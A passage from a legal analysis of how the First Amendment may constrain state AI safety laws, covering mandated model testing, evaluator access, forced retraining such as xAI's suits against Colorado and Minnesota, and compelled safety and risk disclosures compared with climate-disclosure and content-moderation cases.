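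The state's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people and argued that hosting its recruiters forced them to send a message they rejected. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the law regulated the schools' conduct by requiring equal access and left them free to say what they thought of the military. Schools that sent emails or posted notices for other employers had to do the same for military recruiters, but the Court considered that speech incidental. It compared the rule to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, under which an employer has to take down a sign saying "White Applicants Only". A state could similarly argue that the prompts and logs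 in a required test are incidental to the experiment.

A judge who thought that testing slightly burdened expression would probably apply the *O'Brien* test or something weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct, and sometimes a standard close to rational-basis review.

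*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* gives the state another argument. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that the power to forbid something includes the ordinary means of enforcing the ban. Adults have a right to see much of this material, but he held that they have no right to avoid proving their age. The burden on them was therefore incidental, as in *O'Brien*, and the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. By the same reasoning, if a state may keep models with a certain ability off the market, it may make developers check whether their models have it.

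*Paxton* helps a state justify searching for a model's answers only if the state has the power to forbid them. In that case, Texas was checking for access to speech that the First Amendment does not protect when the reader is a child.

Developers can also reply that testing a language model, unlike crash-testing a car, means evaluating words. A state may test a picture book's ink for lead because that test ignores the story. But few judges would accept as product testing a law that made publishers hire a chemist to read every manuscript for dangerous recipes before printing, and an evaluator who scores a chatbot's answers looks a lot like that chemist. The testing rule would also be content-based in the sense of *Reed*, since it would apply only to answers on one subject.

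The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) gives this reply more weight. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. The state barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. The lower courts treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech incidentally, and applied rational-basis review. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1, and sent the case back for more demanding review.

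Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that it did not matter whether the statute usually regulated conduct, such as the use of electric shocks. Applied to Chiles, it regulated only what she said, and calling her words a "treatment" did not change that. He accepted that a burden on speech can be incidental when a law restricts speech because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or when a law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content, as a ban on outdoor fires does.

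NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, reads the *Chiles* ruling as closing off the claim that a law against certain AI recommendations regulates business conduct, but that goes further than the decision. Chiles was a person talking to her clients, and Colorado had forbidden her to express one side of an argument. A duty to run a test, taken alone, forbids no answer and does not stop the developer from releasing the model. The chemist comparison has a similar weakness, because a manuscript is a finished statement that its author wants people to read, while a model under test has not yet produced any output for the public. Still, *Chiles* means a state can't win simply by writing "safety evaluation" in the statute, because a court will look at what the evaluation covers and what happens afterwards.

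### Letting an outside evaluator in

*FAIR* fits a duty to admit evaluators even better, because the dispute was about access. The law schools had to let in military recruiters they disagreed with, who spoke on the premises, whereas an outside evaluator would mostly type questions into a model and take notes.

A developer might cite *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not make a utility include another group's messages in the billing envelopes that carried its own newsletter to customers. In *FAIR*, the Court explained that the earlier challengers had won because the speech they had to accommodate affected their own message. A model's answers to an evaluator in a closed test reach no customer, so they don't alter what the developer tells the public. If the evaluator later publishes a critical report, the report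 is the evaluator's speech, and the developer can dispute it.

Developers have stronger objections to inspections outside the First Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, that the city could not make hotels hand over guest records without first giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A testing law that let officials examine unreleased model weights at any time could face a similar challenge. Companies would also object that inspections could expose trade secrets. Careful procedures can meet both concerns, but they cannot meet the objection that the state should not be asking what a model says at all.

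### Two tests that look alike

The Supreme Court's recent cases give a judge reasons to distinguish a state law that requires developers to test whether a frontier model gives usable help with making a biological weapon from one that requires them to test it for political bias. The testing would be similar under both laws: staff would write a few hundred questions, collect the model's answers and have people score them against a guide. But it seems wrong to uphold both laws on the theory that testing is conduct, or to apply strict scrutiny to both on the theory that a test is content-based whenever it depends on what a model says.

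To defend the biological test, the state would first argue that it fits the first situation Gorsuch described. Making a biological weapon is a crime, so the state is testing for answers that contribute to unlawful conduct. In *Chiles*, by contrast, the clients wanted help with changes in their own lives that Colorado agreed they could lawfully attempt. If the state could ban models that help people make biological weapons, *Paxton* would support a duty to test for that help.

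The developer would answer that the danger still comes from communication. Much of what a would-be attacker needs to know about viruses is also useful to students and vaccine researchers, who are breaking no law. The developer would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups. The government said it was regulating conduct, but the challengers wanted to teach such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court held that, as applied to them, the law regulated speech because of its content.

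The government won *Holder*, which makes the precedent less useful to developers. The Court said in *Paxton* that *Holder* is the only free-speech case in which it has held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it. That result depended on deference to the executive branch about national security and foreign affairs. Congress could ask for similar deference if it required biological testing. California would have a harder time and would need more evidence of the danger.

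The strength of a free-speech challenge also depends on what the test measures. A test of whether the model helps a novice complete the difficult steps of producing a biological agent is closely tied to the crime the state wants to prevent. If the test instead counted every accurate answer about pathogens, it would measure how well the model teaches biology, and the developer could fairly argue that the state was treating knowledge as the hazard.

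A political-bias test isn't tied to any crime. Someone has to decide what a balanced answer on abortion or immigration would be, and the score measures how far the model departs from that person's idea of balance. The state can't claim that its interest is unrelated to content, because the test looks only at political content. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court also rejected Texas's argument that it could regulate private companies' speech to correct the mix of viewpoints on social media.

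A developer that knows a regulator will see its model's test scores has a reason to adjust the model's answers in advance, even if the state says it is only measuring. If the scores stayed in the company's files and had no consequences, the burden would be small and a challenger might have trouble showing any injury, but the law would then be of little use to the regulator.

Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion in *Chiles*, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, offers the clearest basis for treating a test for biological weapons differently from a test for political bias. Kagan agreed that Colorado's law was invalid because it favoured one view over another, but said a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question. She wrote that strict scrutiny is appropriate when there is a realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas, and that the Court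 has often relaxed its review when that risk is absent. Biological weapons have no constituency in American politics, so a test for them is unlikely to conceal an attack on one side of a debate, while a test for political bias could easily conceal one. A lower court could follow Kagan's reasoning but wouldn't have to, because she was writing about doctors and counsellors and spoke for only two justices, while the majority repeated the general rule that content-based laws face strict scrutiny.

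Other tests are easier to classify. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network by itself raises little free-speech difficulty under *Corley*. Evaluators who check whether a model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently by race are looking for bias in decisions that civil-rights law already governs. Colorado's AI Act addressed this kind of bias and led to the first major suit over whether a state may make a developer change its model.

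### Ordering a developer to change the model

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 required reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" when AI systems affected important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. The duty applied to companies that developed or used such systems, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect.

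Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) summarizes the complaint. xAI alleged that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to alter the training, instructions and outputs of its chatbot, Grok, to suit Colorado's positions on contested subjects, by making it disclose how it reduced bias, and by burdening its users' right to receive information. It relied on *Moody* and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Its other claims were that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, that the law was too vague, and that it violated equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

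According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, the complaint describes Grok as built to follow evidence and reason without regard to political correctness. xAI said the law would instead make it promote Colorado's views, particularly on racial justice.

The free-speech claim was strongest for conversation. If Colorado had dictated Grok's answers about racial justice, *Chiles* and *Moody* would both have been serious obstacles. But the duty of care concerned consequential decisions. When a bank uses a model to reject loan applicants, the rejection is an act, and a state may forbid discriminatory lending however the bank reaches its decisions. The state could have compared the case to the employer's sign in *FAIR*. xAI's best answer would have been that the same weights may serve both the bank and a person chatting about politics, so retraining them for lending could change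 the model's answers about politics. That effect would need evidence, because a company can often adjust a lending product with separate instructions or a filter and leave the chatbot alone.

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that it was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law. The department based its announcement on equal protection, not free speech. It objected that Colorado was making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarizes the department's theory that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until outcomes matched across demographic groups. This argument does not depend on whether anything in a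 model is speech, so it would not help xAI challenge a biological-weapon test.

The court never ruled on the claims. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that the April 27 pause in enforcement came from the parties' joint motion. xAI agreed to wait for the state's final rules, or for a replacement law, before moving for a preliminary injunction. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after the court decided the injunction motion.

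Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains that the new act drops the required impact assessments and the duty to prevent discriminatory results. From January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision about them, and developers must give technical documentation to the businesses that use their systems. In early October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on October 26.

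No judge held that Colorado lacked the power to require changes to a model, so the new act should not be counted as a free-speech victory. xAI's suit may have added pressure, but businesses had been attacking the original law since 2024, and a working group that Polis had convened published its proposed changes on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued. If xAI renews its challenge against the new act, most of the argument will be about required notices and documents.

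xAI's suit against Minnesota has also produced no ruling on speech so far. A state law in force since August 1, 2026 bans technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. That is effectively a duty to build an image generator that will not make them. xAI called the law an overbroad, content-based restriction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the trial court denied an injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

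### Written values as expression

The most developed argument against forced retraining came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, claiming retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. In a blog post titled *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, argued that *303 Creative* gave the company a second free-speech claim.

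Lorie Smith, the designer in *303 Creative*, wanted to make custom wedding websites but believed marriage was between a man and a woman. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her create expressive work with a message she rejected. Özden compares her websites to Claude. Anthropic's staff write a long document, which they call a constitution, setting out the values they want the model to have. They use it to produce training examples and rank the model's possible answers.

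In his account, Anthropic expresses itself when it writes the document and again when it trains the model, because people have to judge how to instil the values and when the model has become too cautious or too preachy. He treats the weights as the finished work, and compares forcing the company to write different values and train a model on them to forcing Smith to design a website for a wedding she opposed. He presents this argument as a way to avoid deciding whether a chatbot's answers are the company's speech, since the compulsion happens before the model answers anyone.

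Özden's first step is sound, because a constitution for a model is an essay about ethics, and a law that dictated its contents would be compelled speech. It is harder to extend the argument from the document to the weights. In *303 Creative*, Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court did not have to decide how to tell whether something is expressive. A developer would have to prove that its weights are. *FAIR* is also a problem, because the Court held there that conduct is not inherently expressive if people can understand its message only with an accompanying explanation. People cannot find Anthropic's values by looking at the weights. They learn them by reading the constitution, which the company could go on publishing, or by talking to the model, which brings back the question about outputs that Özden hoped to avoid.

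Özden's argument could also protect too much. Any developer could write its preferences into a constitution and then object to a law that conflicted with them. xAI could describe Grok's commitment to evidence and reason as a value of this kind. Özden recognizes this danger and imagines a company whose robot bodyguards kill innocent people because their written values allow deadly force too readily. He would apply strict scrutiny to a law against training robots to kill, but not to a law barring robots from killing people. The company could comply with the second law by adding a physical safety mechanism or a software filter, and could keep its constitution. He still thinks protection is necessary, because without it Congress could require every model to praise the president.

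The distinction between regulating values and regulating results is useful, but it works better for robots than for chatbots. If a robot kills someone, that is conduct, however the robot learned to do it. When the forbidden result is an answer, a statute written only in terms of outputs still regulates words, and under *Chiles* the state can't avoid review by relabelling them. The distinction would therefore support a ban on unassisted computer attacks more strongly than a ban on detailed help with a virus, though the state could still argue that such help is closely tied to a crime.

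His approach would also treat developers differently under the same law. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply with a ban on dangerous results by filtering answers or closing suspicious accounts. A company that releases its weights can't filter what people do with their copies, so it may have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. Özden says that a neutral law would probably face the *O'Brien* test if retraining were the only way to comply. Courts might therefore apply intermediate scrutiny for open-weight developers but not for companies that host their own models, even though the state has the least control over open-weight models after release.

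He also says that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would face only rational-basis review because they are content-neutral. Both laws make companies publish documents on a particular subject, so that claim is doubtful for the publication duties. It is more plausible for the safeguards, which come from the developer's own framework. A company that chose its own precautions can't easily claim that the state imposed outside values on its model.

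The August 2026 ruling that bears most closely on this argument concerned social media feeds, not language models. Meta, TikTok and Google had challenged a California law that bars social media companies from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. In the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the companies were unlikely to show that these feeds were expressive. Their algorithms predict what each user will watch or like, and he wrote that a system showing someone cat videos does not reflect any view the company holds about cats.

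The companies pointed out that people had designed the systems and chosen their goals. Davila replied that human involvement does not make something expressive if it otherwise conveys no message. This weakens the part of Özden's argument that relies on the many judgements researchers make during training, because engineers also make many judgements when they tune a feed.

The rest of the ruling helps him. Davila contrasted the feeds with the companies' rules against content such as hate speech. People had written those rules, and he said they carried a "moral valence". Enforcing them was expressive, and the California law did not affect it. A constitution that sets out what a model should refuse, and why, is much more like those rules than like a formula for predicting clicks. Davila also declined to treat a whole feed as expressive merely because some moral judgements went into it, although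 the companies said that enforcing the rules and compiling the feeds were inseparable.

A judge who took the same approach to a language model would ask which part of its behaviour the state wanted to change. Suppose the model had picked up an ability to attack computer networks while learning to write software. If the state ordered the developer to remove that ability, the developer would struggle to show that it expressed a message. The developer would have a strong claim if the state ordered it to change how the model discusses abortion and the developer had written a policy on the subject. The ruling is preliminary, however, and comes from a single trial judge, who noted that fuller evidence could change the result. It also concerns feeds made of other people's posts, whereas a model's answers are new text, which gives an AI developer an argument that the social media companies did not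 have.

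## Duties to publish: which test applies

In the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Otis Wright held that California's two climate-disclosure laws had to pass First Amendment review because their main purpose and effect was to compel speech. California had argued that the laws regulated conduct. It compared them to the rules that make companies tell investors about business risks, which the Supreme Court has listed among the communications that government may regulate without violating the First Amendment. Wright rejected the comparison because the climate laws covered any business above a revenue threshold and the state also wanted them to make companies cut their emissions.

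Most disclosure cases depend on two choices by the court. The court first decides whether the required statement is commercial speech, and applies strict scrutiny if it isn't. If it is, the court chooses between the *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* tests. In the Ninth Circuit, a state that loses the argument over *Zauderer* can still try to satisfy *Central Hudson*.

The Supreme Court's main guidance on what counts as commercial speech is in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about pamphlets that a condom manufacturer wanted to mail to the public. Some of the pamphlets discussed sexually transmitted disease in general terms, but the Court still treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and served the company's economic interest. It added that commercial speech need not have all of these features. A mandatory risk report usually refers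 to a product, but it is not an advertisement, and many companies would rather not write one. Its status as commercial speech is therefore open to argument, unlike that of a food label.

### Correcting deception or informing buyers

In cases about labels and warnings, the main dispute is usually how far *Zauderer* extends. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a disclosure rule adequately protects an advertiser's rights if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception. Many businesses read "preventing deception" as a limit. They argue that the state may make a company add information to a misleading advertisement, but that a company that has misled nobody keeps its ordinary right to choose what it says. The Court's later practice gives them some support. In *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), it upheld another disclosure under *Zauderer* that also addressed misleading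 advertising, by firms that offered debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy. Judge Bernal noted the same pattern when he declined to apply *Zauderer* to California's training-data law.

The opposing view relies on the same concern for buyers that led the Court to protect commercial speech. Robert Post, a law professor at Yale, argues in "Compelled Commercial Speech" (*West Virginia Law Review*, 2015) that courts should not treat a rule that informs buyers like one that silences a seller. Deception was simply the reason Ohio gave for its rule, and a state with a different good reason, such as public health, should get the same lenient review. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the deception-only reading a minority position but warn that its success would unsettle the law on many product labels.

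The full D.C. Circuit adopted the broader reading in *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture* (2014). A federal rule required labels on cuts of meat to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Nobody claimed that unlabelled meat deceived shoppers. The court upheld the rule anyway, citing the long history of such labels, shoppers' interest in buying American, and the usefulness of the information in a disease outbreak. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but put more weight on history, because he did not think a government could justify a disclosure merely by saying that consumers wanted to know.

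A year later, a panel of the same court read *Zauderer* much more narrowly in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). Congress was worried that trade in tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold was funding the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so it required companies that used these minerals to investigate their suppliers. A company that could not rule out a link to armed groups had to report that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The panel struck down the required phrase, two to one. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that *Zauderer* covers advertising and labels at the point of sale, and a report to the securities regulator was neither. In an earlier opinion in the case, he had said that the phrase made a company confess that its products were "ethically tainted". Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, writing that the phrase was accurate, had a defined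 meaning, and left companies free to explain it.

Srinivasan's answer is persuasive on the wording, since readers of securities filings are used to defined terms. But the ruling weakened the disclosure scheme less than its reasoning might suggest. Companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports. The only change was that they no longer had to describe themselves in the government's phrase.

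The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and giving a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. The Court ruled against both requirements, 5–4.

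*Zauderer* did not apply to the first notice because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is, as Justice Thomas put it, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have advertised its own programmes. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied to the second notice, because that notice failed even under *Zauderer*. The state had shown only a hypothetical need for it, and the burden was heavy. A centre with a two-word billboard would have had to add a 29-word statement in large type, and in some counties in as many as 13 languages.

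*NIFLA* supports both sides of the dispute over deception. Thomas did not limit *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, and he wrote that the Court was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That passage would be odd if every required disclosure had to correct a deceptive advertisement. But a challenger can say that a new kind of warning has no long history. The decision also gave "uncontroversial" more force than before, and Thomas did not explain whether it refers to political disputes, scientific disputes or both.

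### Warnings about disputed risks

The Ninth Circuit first gave the word "controversial" a narrow meaning. Berkeley, California, had required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket may expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the court held that *Zauderer* applies to disclosures that serve any substantial government interest, including health. It found the notice factual because each sentence was literally true, and federal regulators already made manufacturers put similar advice in their manuals. Scientists disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous, but the court saw no need to settle that, since the ordinance did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy.

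Later panels treated scientific disagreement as enough. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that the state lists as known to cause cancer. One is acrylamide, which forms when people roast coffee or fry potatoes. The state had relied on animal studies, while dozens of studies of people had found no clear link between acrylamide in food and cancer. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits to enforce the warning. The usual wording referred to a chemical "known" to cause cancer, which an ordinary reader would take to mean that eating the food was dangerous.

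In the next case, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), California tried harder to word its warning neutrally. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators had concluded that it probably was not. The state offered a warning that attributed each view to the body that held it. The majority still refused to apply *Zauderer*, reasoning that the warning gave undue prominence to one side of an unresolved debate. It applied *Central Hudson* instead and held that the state could have spread the message on its own website or in an advertising campaign.

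These decisions are hard to reconcile, because the last glyphosate warning was as literally accurate as Berkeley's notice. One difference is that Berkeley's notice described a federal guideline and how a user might exceed it, while Proposition 65 made sellers tell customers that their product might cause cancer, which most regulators doubted. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be drawing an unstated line between disclosures that explain how a product works and disclosures that imply it is harmful. That distinction would explain the results better than the word "uncontroversial". It would also be an awkward rule for safety regulation, because a warning about a danger always implies some harm.

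An October 2026 lawsuit challenging California's AB 56 raises the same difficulty. Starting January 1, 2027, the law requires social media companies to show young users a mental health warning when they first open an app each day and again after three hours of use. The warning must state that the Surgeon General has warned that social media is associated with significant mental health harms, and that it has not been proven safe for young users.

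The state's best precedent would be *CTIA*, because the Surgeon General did issue such a warning. But the glyphosate label failed even though its attribution was accurate, and researchers disagree about how much harm social media causes. The size and length of the warning will matter too. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), eleven Ninth Circuit judges blocked a city rule that required health warnings to fill 20 percent of advertisements for sugary drinks. The court found the rule unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*, because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

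AB 56 should be harder to defend than the frontier laws because the state wrote the required text. A developer that has to publish a safety framework chooses its own words. That freedom helps the state less in defending a law when the required subject forces the company to take a position, as the Ninth Circuit held in two 2024 cases.

### Reports on content moderation and on risks to children

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to send the attorney general a report twice a year. Each company had to state whether its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to give any definitions. The legislature later added the distribution of controlled drugs. For each subject, the company also had to describe its policies and report how many posts staff, users or software had flagged,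 how many it had acted on, and how often people had viewed them. A material omission could cost up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X Corp., the owner of X (formerly Twitter), asked a trial court to block the law. The judge applied *Zauderer* and refused. He reasoned that the law only required a company to identify its existing policies, and that a report is not controversial merely because its subject is. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith accepted that a social media company's terms of service may be commercial speech. But he held that the company's opinions about those terms, and its reasons for them, are a different kind of speech because they convey its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

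California had described the law as a transparency measure about a product. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" If the state could turn any required disclosure into commercial speech by saying that customers might care about it, he wrote, it could make a social media company reveal its managers' political affiliations, which some customers would certainly want to know. He acknowledged that earlier Ninth Circuit cases had treated contract negotiations, personal sales pitches and product warnings as commercial speech, even though such statements do more than propose a sale. But those statements conveyed the terms of an actual or possible transaction, while the reports conveyed a view about what the terms should be.

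Strict scrutiny applied because the reports were not commercial speech and the law was content-based. California did not argue that the law could survive that test. Smith suggested that users could learn what they needed if a company had to disclose whether it moderated certain categories, but not how it defined them, or if it had to publish a sample of removed posts. He did not promise that either rule would be constitutional.

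His distinction between a policy and an opinion about it is hardest to apply to a company that already defines hate speech in its public terms, because repeating that definition in a report would reveal no new opinion. The distinction is easier to accept for the figures, because to count posts as "extremism", a company has to sort real users' speech into the state's categories and publish the result. The Ninth Circuit did not follow the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied *Zauderer* to disclosure rules in Texas and Florida, because those states had asked companies to describe their moderation standards generally, without naming controversial subjects. The Ninth Circuit left open whether the neutral parts of AB 587 were valid, and X had not appealed over the duty to post terms of service publicly. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the provisions that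 the court had found likely unconstitutional, and paid about $346,000 of X's legal fees.

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same three judges decided less than a month before *X Corp.*, is closer to AI safety reporting because the documents at issue were risk assessments. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to write a risk assessment before offering the public any new service that children were likely to use. The business had to identify risks to children from its handling of data, including whether the design could expose them to harmful content, and draw up a timetable for reducing those risks. It had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request, and the state would keep it confidential.

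The court held that the requirement likely failed strict scrutiny. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, it found that the required speech was not commercial because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk that children are exposed to harmful content". Judge Smith added that California was in effect enlisting private companies as censors, since each had to decide which lawful material might harm a child and then plan how to limit it. Keeping the document confidential did not remove the problem, because the company still had to create it. The Supreme Court had also applied the First Amendment in 2021 to a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state in confidence. The court mentioned educating parents and children, encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, and enforcing existing criminal laws as less restrictive options.

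A state defending AI safety reports can use another part of the same opinion. The court said that a duty to measure some kinds of risk and disclose them to the government might not be a problem. It objected to this law because the risk to be measured was that children would see speech the state disliked. Assessing whether an AI model can break into a power company's network does not involve that risk, but assessing whether a chatbot gives people harmful information comes much closer to it.

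The litigation over the rest of the act continued. In 2025 the trial judge blocked the whole statute, and in March 2026 the same Ninth Circuit panel partly reversed her and narrowed the injunction (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that NetChoice had not met the standard for blocking the act's coverage definition or its age-estimation rule on their face, but that the court found the challenged limits on using children's data and on manipulative design probably too vague. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the trial judge had misapplied *Moody*'s rules for facial challenges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the law, welcomed the decision as a rebuke to overbroad lawsuits (*Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, 2026). None of these rulings concerned the risk assessments, so the 2024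 reasoning about them is still Ninth Circuit law.

### California's climate-disclosure laws

Until November 2026, a challenger could read the two 2024 decisions as a threat to almost any corporate risk report. The Ninth Circuit then applied them to corporate reporting on greenhouse gases, which includes both measurements and predictions.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both climate laws in 2023. SB 253 applies to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California, about 2,000 by one estimate in the court record. They must report emissions in three categories taken from an international accounting standard. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers other emissions along its supply chain and from customers' use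 of its products. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. The chairman of U-Haul's parent company told the court that complying with both laws would cost the company at least $3 million a year. But the main objection was to what companies would have to say. In a brief supporting the challengers, the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) argued that companies would have to repeat the state's views on climate change or explain why they disagreed. California's lawyer told the appeals judges that the laws required only information that would help investors make decisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

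Judge Wright had refused to block either law in August 2025. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* records that the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal, but left SB 253 in force. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel largely reached the same result. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on both 2024 cases, dissented in part.

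The majority held that the rules on Scopes 1 and 2 were probably valid. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that emissions figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may point to lower returns. The figures were facts about a company's own operations, and companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's policies. That made the figures commercial speech, although they advertised nothing and many readers would be investors, not customers. The court then applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies that found emissions falling by about 7 to 8 percent where governments required such reporting.

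California still lost on one of its three justifications, that the figures would correct misleading environmental claims. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court found no evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. Given that finding, *Zauderer* would not have applied if it covered only disclosures that correct deception. Nguyen had defended that narrow reading in 2019, in a separate opinion in the San Francisco soft-drink case. This time she left the question open because the Scope 1 and 2 rules passed the stricter test anyway. A state can therefore defend a factual report in the Ninth Circuit without showing that *Zauderer* applies, provided it has evidence that the report serves its purpose.

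Scope 3 failed because it made companies report on what other people did. The majority considered that too remote from a company's own operations and dealings with investors to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court doubted that either would be accurate enough to justify the duty. It suggested voluntary reporting or state estimates as alternatives. The challengers had also proposed state estimates in place of Scopes 1 and 2, but the court rejected that alternative because a less demanding test applied to those scopes.

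SB 261 failed as well. According to Morrison Foerster, the majority distinguished a company's record of past emissions from its predictions about future lawsuits, laws and damage to its reputation. The majority also objected that a company would have to say how climate change ought to affect its business strategy, which is a value judgement on a politically contested subject. One of the less restrictive alternatives it suggested was that California regulate emissions directly, although that could cost companies far more than writing a report.

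The decision suggests that a duty to publish the results of a completed AI test is easier to defend than a duty to publish a forecast of catastrophe. Biological weapons divide American politics much less sharply than climate change does, which should help a state defend AI reports. But AI developers have no way to measure dangerous abilities that is as settled as the standard companies use for emissions, which should make the reports harder to defend. The court was also worried about contested value judgements, which a forecast about a model's abilities need not contain.

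The ruling is preliminary and may not last. The trial court still has to decide whether the Scope 3 rule can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the duties that survived could fall too. WilmerHale expected the parties to seek further review, with a petition for rehearing generally due around November 23.

### The courts for New York and Illinois

Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal judges elsewhere. Appeals in a federal challenge to New York's RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit, and appeals over the Illinois law would go to the Seventh. This matters most in New York, because the Second Circuit has long taken the broader view of *Zauderer*.

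In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont rule that dairies disclose the use of a synthetic growth hormone. Vermont had not claimed that the milk was unsafe, and the court held that consumer curiosity alone was too weak a reason to compel speech. Five years later, in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the court upheld another Vermont law, which sought to reduce pollution by requiring labels on lamps containing mercury so that people would not throw them out with the rubbish. The court held that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure rule is not meant to prevent deception. In 2009, it used the same reasoning to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants print calorie counts on their menus. The restaurants argued that the rule made calories look more important than other facts about food, but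 the court thought the city could choose which facts to require.

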